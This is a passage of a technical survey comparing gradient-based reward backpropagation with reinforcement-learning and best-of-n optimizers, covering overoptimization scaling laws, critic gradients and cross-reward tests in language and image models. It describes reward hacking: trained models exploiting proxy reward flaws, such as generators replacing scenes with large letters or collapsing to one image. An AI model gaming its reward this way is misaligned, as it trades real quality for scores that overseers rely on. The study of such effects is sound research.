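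For each prompt, GRPO divides each sample's difference from the mean reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for one prompt and 1 for another, a point of reward counts ten times as much for the first prompt, and the update no longer follows the gradient of average reward. Tighkhorshid and colleagues avoid this by standardizing over the whole batch, but they cap the result at five standard deviations, so an image with a reward eight standard deviations above the mean counts as if it were five above. PPO also clips probability ratios, which discards part of the gradient once the policy has moved away from the one that drew the samples.

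Pathwise methods distort their gradients too. Most training runs of either kind use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight by its recent size. This rescaling is nonlinear, so two gradient estimates with the same average can produce different average updates. If noise dominates the gradient for some weight, Adam still takes a nearly full-sized step in a mostly random direction.

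Pathwise gradients can be wrong when the reward has jumps. Let the reward be 1 when $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise, with $\theta = 0$ and unit noise. Raising $\theta$ makes a positive $x$ more likely, so the expected reward rises at a rate of 0.40. The score-function estimate averages 0.40 because it doesn't differentiate the reward. The pathwise estimate is zero for every sample because the reward is flat on both sides of the jump. If the reward also includes a small slope of $-0.1x$, the true gradient is 0.30, but the pathwise estimate is −0.1 for every sample. It has the wrong sign even though its variance is zero.

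A smooth substitute for the reward avoids this but gives the optimizer a different target. Clark and colleagues replaced the size of a JPEG file with the distance between an image and its compressed copy. Any difference between their results and those of a reinforcement-learning run on actual file sizes could come from the reward as well as the optimizer.

### Measurements on a continuous language model

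Han, Hu and Liu (2026) measured both estimators on the same samples in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. Their 105-million-parameter model, ELF-B, generates text much as a flow model generates an image. It starts from noise, denoises the vectors for all token positions together, and picks the tokens only at the end. They fine-tuned it on four kinds of puzzle, including Game24 (make 24 from four numbers) and Countdown (reach a target from four or five). A program checks each answer and returns 1 or 0.

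Han and colleagues trained a *critic* to get around the jumps in token choice and in the checker. The critic is a copy of the denoiser with an extra output that predicts, from the half-finished vectors, whether the final answer will be correct. The pathwise gradient is the critic's derivative, backpropagated through a single denoising step. The score-function gradient uses the checker's results directly, and CFRL-GRR is the method that trains with it.

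Before any reinforcement learning, they computed the pathwise and score-function gradients at step 24 of 64 on Game24. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the average gradient divided by the typical deviation of a single sample from it. With 256 samples, pure noise would give a ratio of 0.0625. They also measured the cosine between the average gradients of two random halves of the batch. As a control, they set every reward difference to 1, which makes the true average gradient zero.

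| Estimator | Signal-to-noise, 256 samples | Half-batch cosine, 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function, mean baseline | 0.061 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Score-function, GRPO normalization | 0.065 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Control with zero mean | 0.063 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Pathwise, through the critic | 0.177 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The cosines give an estimate of each method's variance. If the total variance of one sample is $V$ times the squared length of the true gradient, the estimates from two halves of $n$ samples each should have a cosine of about $1/(1+V/n)$. The three pathwise cosines all fit a $V$ of about 34. The score-function estimate shows no agreement even at 2,048 samples, but a true cosine of 0.05 could easily go undetected against this control. That cosine would imply a $V$ of about 19,000, so on these figures the score-function method needs at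 least 500 times as many samples as the pathwise method for the same precision.

However, the comparison favors the pathwise estimate, because the critic had already learned from about 16,000 Game24 attempts. Part of the pathwise estimate's low variance comes from that data, while the score-function estimate uses only the current batch. When a learned reward model replaces the checker, the pathwise optimizer gets the same advantage without extra training, because the reward model is already trained.

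The noise in the score-function gradient also depends on what the model randomizes. Han and colleagues ran the half-batch test on GPT-2, an ordinary language model that samples one token at a time, and its gradient reached a cosine of 0.35 at 1,024 samples. Each random choice in GPT-2 is a token, which usually matters to the answer. ELF-B adds noise to 512 numbers at each of 56 positions, or 28,672 coordinates per step, and few of them seem to matter. Image generators add the same kind of noise, but the ELF-B result can't fully apply to them, because DDPO raises the aesthetic score with a score-function gradient. Clark and colleagues report that the score reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries.

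The gradients from two halves of a batch can point in the same wrong direction. Han and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient over 1,024 samples, rescaled it as in Adam's first step, moved the model once along it, and measured the change in accuracy on held-out puzzles. They expressed the length of the move as a fraction of the distance a full pathwise training run covers.

| Length of move | Game24, pathwise | Game24, score-function | Countdown, pathwise | Countdown, score-function |
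|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| 1/4 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| 1/2 | +4.4 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +3.9 | −2.1 |

The changes are in percentage points. The pathwise direction is clearly useful at a quarter and a half of the distance on both tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the score-function move has no measurable effect. The Countdown results support this, but the Game24 results are less clear. On Game24, the score-function gain at 1/16 of the distance was almost the same as the pathwise gain, and its 95% interval, 0.2 to 1.7 points, excludes zero, though this could be chance given how many lengths were tested.

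Without Adam's rescaling, moving half the distance along the pathwise gradient cut Game24 accuracy by 43 points, to zero. Moving the same distance along the raw score-function gradient cut it by only 2.1 points. More than 90% of the pathwise gradient's squared length came from 1% of the weights, so the raw move pushed a few weights far outside the region where the critic was reliable.

Over full training runs, the better of two pathwise variants raised Game24 accuracy by 14.2 points and CFRL-GRR raised it by 3.4, but CFRL-GRR used only a third to a fifth as much generation and took one update per batch. In another set of Game24 runs, adding a second update and PPO's clipping increased the score-function gain from 1.8 to 6.1 points, so the score-function estimator does improve accuracy, though much less than the pathwise one.

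None of this measures how quickly either optimizer exploits a fixed reward model, because Han and colleagues kept retraining the critic's output layers on fresh, checked answers. They tried a frozen critic in one pathwise run. Its score for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 on the log-odds scale between iterations 250 and 1,500, while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to zero. Accuracy on held-out puzzles peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%. With retraining, it peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. A better frozen critic didn't prevent the collapse. The pathwise method overoptimized severely, but there was no score-function run against the same frozen critic, so the experiment can't show that the pathwise gradient made the collapse come sooner. Whether low variance itself causes exploitation is a separate question.

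### Recovering a direction from reward values

A critic is one way to estimate a gradient from reward values. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) estimates the gradient with a linear regression, without differentiating the reward model.

Their method generates several images for a prompt and scores them. It subtracts a reference image from each image, and the reference's reward from each reward, which leaves image differences $d_j$ and reward differences $b_j$. It then looks for a direction $u$ that predicts the reward differences from the image differences, by minimizing

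$$\sum_j \left(\frac{u\cdot d_j - b_j}{|d_j|}\right)^2 + \lambda|u|^2$$

The second term, with $\lambda = 0.3$, keeps $u$ from becoming huge when there are few images. Finally, training adjusts the generator so that its denoising steps move towards $u$. No gradients pass back through the reward model or the rest of the sampling chain.

In the worked example above, this regression (without the penalty) would do about as well as the score-function estimate when there are few samples. A formula from Wang and Pang gives an expected squared cosine of $(m-1)/d$ for $m$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions give a cosine of about 0.31, compared with 0.30 for the score-function estimate. The regression improves faster as samples are added because it accounts for the overlap between their noise vectors. With 1,001 samples it recovers $w$ exactly, while the score-function estimate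 reaches a cosine of only 0.71.

A thousand images per prompt is still too many. The practical gain comes from regressing on the finished images rather than the noisy arrays that led to them. If the denoiser maps every perturbation into $k$ directions that change a plausible image, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and the reward depends only on those directions, then $k$ replaces $d$ in the formula.

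Wang and Pang tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. PickScore is differentiable, so they could compute its true gradient by backpropagating through the sampler. After 200 updates, the regression on finished images had an average cosine of 0.107 with the true gradient, compared with 0.009 for the regression on noisy arrays. The generator works with 65,536 numbers at this image size, so the cosine for a random direction would typically be about 0.004 from zero. The estimate from finished images is therefore far better than chance, but still mostly wrong for any single image. Training presumably works anyway because errors for different images partly cancel in the shared weights. Training with this estimate reached a PickScore of 23.50 in 38 GPU-hours, while DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method, needed 98.5 on the same hardware.

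The regression gives a direction in the space of finished images, and the chain rule would require backpropagating it through the remaining denoising steps. Wang and Pang tried this, keeping the length of each update the same. After 69 updates the score was 23.18 with the backward pass and 23.48 without it, and each update with the backward pass took twice as much computation. The gap in scores is larger than the difference between two repeats of the standard run. Clark and colleagues similarly found that truncation beat the full gradient, so skipping the later steps' derivatives may help whether the direction comes from the reward model or from a regression.

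When a reward has jumps, the images being compared have to be far enough apart to fall on different sides of a jump. On GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the picture, small perturbations of one image usually leave the score unchanged. Wang and Pang therefore compared images generated from independent noise, and reached a score of 0.92 after 28 GPU-hours. Perturbing a single sampling path gave at most 0.85, and with the smallest perturbations the score fell to about 0.30. For PickScore, nearby images worked better. The regression thus estimates a slope over a distance that the developer can choose, whereas backpropagation uses the slope at a point.

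These methods share features of both classes of optimizer. DiffusionRVGE is sampling-based because it needs only reward values, but its updates follow an estimate of the reward model's gradient. Han and colleagues' method backpropagates like DRaFT, but its critic is learned only from reward values. If a pathwise optimizer finds flaws sooner because it has an accurate direction, an optimizer that uses a good enough regression should find them sooner too. But if the flaws are too fine to show up in the differences between sampled images, like the ripples in the one-dimensional example, backpropagation through the reward model would find flaws that the regression misses.

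At least some reward-model flaws are coarse enough for the regression to pick up. When Wang and Pang trained only on a score for legible text, DiffusionRVGE reached 0.95 in 4.1 GPU-hours, while DiffusionNFT took 25.6. By the end of training, DiffusionRVGE scored 0.98 but often replaced the requested scene with large letters on a flat background. Its held-out rewards had also fallen, PickScore from 22.34 to 20.32 and ImageReward from 0.85 to −0.93. DiffusionNFT overoptimized too, but its final text score was slightly lower, at 0.96, and the damage was somewhat smaller, with a PickScore of 20.94.

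## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against one reward model in language models

The final scores of DiffusionRVGE and DiffusionNFT don't show where each method passed its turning point. Finding that point requires a full curve for each optimizer on the same reward model. Gao and colleagues drew such curves for language models, comparing best-of-n with PPO. Neither best-of-n nor PPO uses the reward model's gradient, so the experiment doesn't show the gradient's effect. It does show that two optimizers with the same access to the reward model can differ greatly on one scale and only slightly on another.

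### The experiment

The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which Gao and colleagues first trained to imitate human-written answers to instructions. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the gold model's 100,000 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. The labels contained no random errors, so the proxies' mistakes came from their limited size and data. The researchers scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

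For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest $n$ in the experiment. There is no such formula for PPO, whose divergence grows during training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty.

Best-of-n results are erratic on a single prompt and form smooth curves only when averaged over many prompts. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose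 to 0.55.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold gain $R$ against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Different formulas fitted the two optimizers:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between optimizers and can change with the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

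The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula was the best of several candidates. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which can't be right, and they say that it probably fails there. Replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$ fixes the slope but gave much worse predictions at larger distances. Replacing $\ln d$ with a power of $d$ adds a third coefficient, and the best fits had small exponents, which make a power behave almost like a logarithm.

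The turning point is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

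The formulas also give the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. For best-of-n it is $\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance at the peak and therefore four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning it is $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times the distance at the peak and about 7.4 times the divergence. These ratios don't depend on the coefficients, so if the formulas hold at these distances, reinforcement learning always declines more gradually relative to its own peak.

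Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so this example uses invented ones. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n reaches its peak gold gain of 0.80 at $d = 2$, or 4 nats. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gain of 0.90 at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, or 20.1 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning | $n$ needed for best-of-n |
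|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 147 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 22,000 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 24 million |
| 20.1 | −0.43 | 0.90 | 1.4 billion |

Best-of-n looks like the better method in the first two rows, but far more prone to overoptimization in the last three. The comparison in the last three rows matters less in practice, because nobody draws 24 million answers to one prompt, a figure given in the last column.

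### Nats against proxy reward

The real curves had the same pattern. Per nat of divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues explain this by how the two methods move away from the starting model. Best-of-n searches close to it, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO starts each update from the policy that the previous update produced, so it can keep moving away. Some of that movement increases the divergence without affecting the reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that leave both reward models' scores unchanged. Noise in the score-function gradient adds to the divergence in the same way.

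When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. If reinforcement learning takes five times as many nats to reach its turning point, as in the invented case, but gets there at about the same proxy reward, then most of the factor of five reflects how much divergence each method needs to raise the proxy reward by the same amount, not slower exploitation of the reward model by PPO.

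At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. It also moved further from the starting model, so its higher peak fits poorly with the view that more powerful optimization necessarily does more harm. I would not rely on the size of the difference, because the PPO runs used mostly default settings and different settings could have shifted the reinforcement learning curve.

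### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across all proxy sizes and let only $\beta$ fall as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ sits in an exponent in the formula for reinforcement learning's turning point, a small drop in $\beta$ moves that point a long way. In the invented case, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.18 for both methods moves the turning point from 4.0 to 4.9 nats for best-of-n and from 20.1 to 35.0 for reinforcement learning. The ratio between them rises from 5 to 7, although neither optimizer has changed. A ratio of turning points in nats therefore depends on the reward model as well as the two optimizers, and it won't carry over to another reward model.

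More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if $k$ reward models in turn each cover a distance of $d/k$, with the same coefficients every time:

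$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

In the invented case, four rounds over the distance of 4.48 would raise the gold gain from 0.90 to 2.14, which is surely too optimistic. Under the formula, the gain grows without limit as $k$ grows, because every round restarts near $d = 0$, where the slope is unrealistically steep. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must fail at some $k$, and they didn't test the prediction. Some increase is plausible, however, and Han and colleagues saw something similar when retraining their critic prevented the collapse in accuracy.

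Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a larger model might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

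At any given KL divergence, a run with the KL penalty had a higher proxy score than a run without it, but its gold score was not measurably higher. The penalty mainly made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

The penalty also makes proxy reward harder to use as a common scale. If penalized and unpenalized runs have the same gold score at each divergence, their gold scores peak at the same divergence, but the penalized run has a higher proxy score at that peak. A developer who learned from an unpenalized run to stop at a proxy score of 1.2 would therefore stop a penalized run too early. The three PRDP runs, which used different penalties, might likewise share a curve against divergence but not against proxy reward.

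Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite two such recent training recipes in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They propose penalizing the squared length of the policy gradient instead, which steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the reward. They reason that errors in a reward model often look like narrow peaks. In one of their runs, a small model learned grade-school mathematics with another language model judging its answers, and the gradient grew just as true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing the gradient's length prevented the collapse, and in their experiments with learned reward models it produced higher win rates than a KL penalty. Their proof assumes continuous outputs, which text doesn't have, and the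 gradient penalty doesn't protect against a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

### The logarithmic formula in other methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that have no separate reward model. The best known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes the pairwise formula for training a reward model and replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with a multiple of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, the log-ratio that PRDP also uses. Training on recorded human choices then adjusts the language model directly.

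One study trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of regularization. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries, and its win rates were used instead of gold scores. Quality rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their starting point, even though these methods don't use a separate proxy reward model. With weak regularization, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

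The formula $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but do not support the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in $d$. The two curves can agree near the peak and differ greatly beyond it, so the choice between them matters for extrapolation.

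Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while their largest did so much less. Gao and colleagues did not find a strong effect of policy size, but they did find that larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. The two results may be compatible, because in DPO one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

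### Other tests of both optimizers on the same proxies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran best-of-n and PPO, again without a KL penalty, against reward models built on Llama 3 8B. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gold-score gain from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

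A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set predicted this outcome better for best-of-n (rank correlation 0.75) than for PPO (0.61). The most informative test pairs for best-of-n contrasted middling responses with poor ones, while those for PPO contrasted the best responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues infer that PPO optimizes more aggressively and so depends more on how the proxy ranks very good responses. But they compared endpoints without matching the two methods for proxy reward or divergence, so PPO may simply have gone further along a similar curve.

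There is also a theoretical reason for the two methods to respond differently to the same reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n, and notes that this isn't true for policy-gradient training. Suppose that four answers have true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the proxy gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 5. Best-of-n picks the best answer from any subset. Policy-gradient training will strongly favour the fourth answer but teach the policy almost nothing about the order of the other three, which is a problem if the policy rarely produces the fourth. Two optimizers can therefore reach different gold scores even when the proxy makes no ranking errors.

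A reward model that does badly under best-of-n tends to do badly under reinforcement learning too. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to samples of up to 1,024 answers, or 5.9 nats. They measured overoptimization as the area between the proxy and true reward curves, divided by the area under the true curve. This measure, which uses only best-of-n data, explained over 70% of the variance in the results of PPO training with the same reward models. It includes any gap between the curves, even the fairly harmless kind in which quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. The result is therefore evidence that the same reward models do badly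 under both methods, but not that quality starts to fall at the same point in both.

### Experiments with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They mainly studied how the best achievable gold score grows with the amount of preference data, but they also compared two ways of optimizing each proxy, using 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 test prompts. The first was best-of-n. The second weighted each response in proportion to the exponential of its scaled proxy reward. This weighting approximates the *reward-tilted distribution*, the policy that would maximize proxy reward minus a KL penalty if training worked perfectly.

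Under both best-of-n and tilting, the peak gold gain grew with the amount of data in the same way, and the same formula fitted almost equally well. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, it explained 99.2% of the variance for best-of-n and 99.1% for tilting. This hints that the large difference in nats between best-of-n and PPO comes from how PPO trains rather than from its objective. But Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 responses instead of training a policy. Reweighting can't produce new responses or take the divergence above $\ln 8{,}192$, or 9.0 nats. A trained policy has neither limit, and the outputs that a reward model misjudges most may be ones that the starting model almost never writes.

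Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using models from the Qwen3 family. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, and their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. They trained the policies with online DPO, which samples two new stories from the current policy, uses the proxy to pick the better one, and makes a DPO update.

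Larger policies sometimes overoptimized sooner in this experiment. With a 4-billion-parameter proxy that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, gold ratings peaked near the end of about 460 steps for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy peaked at the same divergence as the smaller one but took more steps, so the two results conflict when measured in steps. The proxy seems to be part of the reason. With a proxy of the same size that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450, and its peak was higher.

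The proxies that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the policies they trained had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge may have favoured policies trained by proxies that, like it, gave verdicts without reasoning. A different judge preferred those policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show a clear preference. Raychev and colleagues tested neither PPO nor best-of-n, so their experiment provides evidence about the effect of policy size but not about the original contrast between the two optimizers.

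None of these fits includes a pathwise optimizer. Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying candidates on curves from best-of-n and PPO, so neither formula predicts how DRaFT or AlignProp would behave, and a pathwise method might need a third. The comparison against proxy reward suggests a test. If the reward model largely determines the proxy reward at which quality peaks, a pathwise optimizer should peak at roughly the same proxy reward as a sampling-based one, even if it gets there in fewer updates.

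## Reward backpropagation and reinforcement learning in image generators

Researchers can test this prediction on image generators, because the same generator can be tuned on the same reward model with or without the reward model's gradient. The first papers on reward backpropagation, from 2023, compared the two approaches, but mainly on how fast the proxy reward rose.

### Early speed claims

Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, using the 45 animal prompts from the DDPO experiments of Black and colleagues. They report that DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Their plot uses reward queries (the number of images scored) to compare the methods. If the factor of 200 does too, DRaFT reached a score of 7.4 in fewer than 250 queries, while DDPO took 50,000. With DRaFT's batches of four images, 250 queries amount to at most about 62 updates.

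Clark and colleagues plotted corrected DDPO results from Kevin Black, who reran the experiment because the published results came from code with a bug in the aesthetic reward. The two curves therefore reflect different code and settings. Still, it would take very poor settings to explain a factor of 200, and one would expect a large factor because score-function gradients are noisy.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* compares the two methods more directly, running AlignProp and the official DDPO code on the same four A100 GPUs with the same batch size and HPSv2 as the reward. AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The paper reports this as a 25-fold speedup, though the two times give a ratio of 29. It also reports a 25-fold advantage in data efficiency.

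The speedup was measured at a score of 2.8, close to the untuned model's 2.74 on the training prompts. AlignProp reached 3.30 after 100 epochs, so a score of 2.8 represents only 11% of its eventual gain. DDPO ended at 2.87. A speedup over such a small gain is useful to someone with limited compute, but it can't show which method reaches a turning point first.

Speed also varies widely among pathwise methods. Both teams varied the length of the backward pass with HPSv2 as the reward, and their results conflict. The AlignProp scores in this table are divided by ten to match the scale of the others.

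| Denoising steps in the backward pass | DRaFT, 10,000 updates | AlignProp, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| 50 | 0.303 | – |
| Random, 0 to 50 | – | 0.330 |

Backpropagating through one step worked far better than through 50 for Clark and colleagues, but in the AlignProp experiments one step did worse than ten or a random number of steps. The runs differed in prompts, length and settings, so it is hard to say why the results disagree. Two pathwise runs on the same reward model can differ almost as much as AlignProp and DDPO did.

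Clark and colleagues also tried deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a critic and then differentiates it. It learned faster than DRaFT with the full backward pass but more slowly than the truncated versions. Having the exact gradient of the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee the fastest training.

### Collapse, transfer and human judgement

When Clark and colleagues trained a generator on the aesthetic reward, its images improved at first and later became nearly identical. To keep the generator from relying on any particular part of the aesthetic predictor, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, but even a dropout rate of 95% didn't prevent the collapse. This suggests that the generator was exploiting the predictor's broad preference for one kind of picture, since dropout would probably have disrupted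 a flaw that depended on a few units. Rewarding differences between the images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

The simplest form of AlignProp, which backpropagates through all 50 steps, collapsed even faster. Within two epochs, the generator produced the same image for every prompt. Its developers then randomized the length of the backward pass for each update. Neither team reports the proxy reward at which DDPO would have collapsed under the same conditions. In a different experiment, the PRDP comparison, DDPO collapsed at an aesthetic score of 9.52.

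In another experiment, Clark and colleagues deliberately trained a generator to exploit a scorer's errors, rewarding it when the image classifier ResNet-50 mistook one animal for another, such as a mouse for a cat. The tuned generator mostly kept the shape of the requested animal but gave it a cat-like texture. This flaw is obvious, unlike the invisible pixel noise of a typical attack on a classifier, probably because training could only change the generator's weights, and a generator can't easily produce arbitrary noise. A flaw this coarse should also affect the scores of sampled images, so an optimizer without gradients might find it too.

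Clark and colleagues then tested whether gains on one scorer transferred to another. Tuning with DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875, which is 23% of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 itself (to 0.3467). Tuning on PickScore with DRaFT-LV, which learns about twice as fast, gave an HPSv2 score of 0.2870. If DRaFT-LV had reached a higher PickScore by then, as its speed suggests, the additional PickScore gain did not improve HPSv2, and both runs were near or past the peak in HPSv2 score. But a difference of 0.0005 without error bars is weak evidence, and HPSv2 is not a fully independent check because it shares a base network with PickScore.

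They also tested transfer in the other direction, from HPSv2 to PickScore, and looked for ways to limit overoptimization. Multiplying the trained adapter by a constant below 1, which moves the weights partway back towards the original model, worked better than stopping early. Both methods lower the HPSv2 score. If scaling keeps PickScore higher at the same HPSv2 score, then two models from one training run can have equal proxy rewards but different quality. The proxy reward at the turning point would then depend on the path training took as well as on the reward model.

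On new prompts, the model tuned with AlignProp had an HPSv2 score of 3.32, compared with 2.86 for the untuned model. The gain therefore generalized beyond the training prompts, but HPSv2 was also the reward model used for tuning. Some of the gain could come from exploiting a flaw in HPSv2, since a generator that has learned to do this will usually do it on new prompts too.

Human ratings from the same paper are better evidence. For each comparison, raters gave 500 answers about which image looked better and 500 about which matched the prompt.

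| AlignProp against | Better image quality | Better match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

People judged the pictures better after reward backpropagation than before it, even though it had raised the proxy more than four times as much as DDPO had. The ratings can't show where quality peaks, because they cover only one AlignProp model. They also aren't fully independent of training, because the developers used human evaluations to choose how many steps to backpropagate through.

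DDPO did surprisingly badly in these ratings. On the log-odds scale used for reward models, AlignProp leads the untuned model by 1.34 in image quality and leads DDPO by 1.54, which implies that DDPO's images would win only 45% of comparisons with the untuned model's. With 500 answers per comparison, that is within sampling error of 50%, so DDPO probably hadn't improved image quality noticeably. It may have needed more training.

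### A cross-reward test of both families

Zhang and colleagues focused on overoptimization in a study using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They state that reinforcement-learning methods are less susceptible to it than reward backpropagation, but also less sample-efficient.

The claim could mean that reinforcement learning keeps more held-out reward at the same proxy reward, or only that it is slower. The cross-reward test can distinguish the two because it plots the held-out score against the proxy reward.

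Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for overoptimization in both families. They argue that basing the reward on the finished image, as DDPO, DRaFT and AlignProp do, ignores useful information from the intermediate steps and encourages overfitting. Their policy-gradient method, TDPO, gives every denoising step its own reward. A small critic network predicts the final score from the half-finished image, and the step's reward is the actual final score minus this prediction. For example, if an image ends with a score of 6.0 and the critic predicted 5.8 at one step and 6.1 at another, the two steps receive rewards of 0.2 and −0.1. TDPO also updates the weights after every denoising step, whereas the earlier methods update them after a whole batch.

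An improved version, TDPO-R, periodically resets the critic's active neurons. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced overoptimization and that inactive neurons seemed to protect against it. They suggest that active neurons overfit to what the critic saw early in training. They had expected the inactive neurons to be the problem, since earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that inactive neurons reduce a network's ability to learn.

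The TDPO-R paper reports that its methods balance sample efficiency and cross-reward performance better than existing methods. This is evidence that a sampling-based method can do well on both counts. The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution, however, because TDPO-R differs from AlignProp in its rewards, update schedule and critic, as well as in how it uses the reward model. Resetting a critic's neurons also changes overoptimization without changing access to the gradient.

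### A matched comparison

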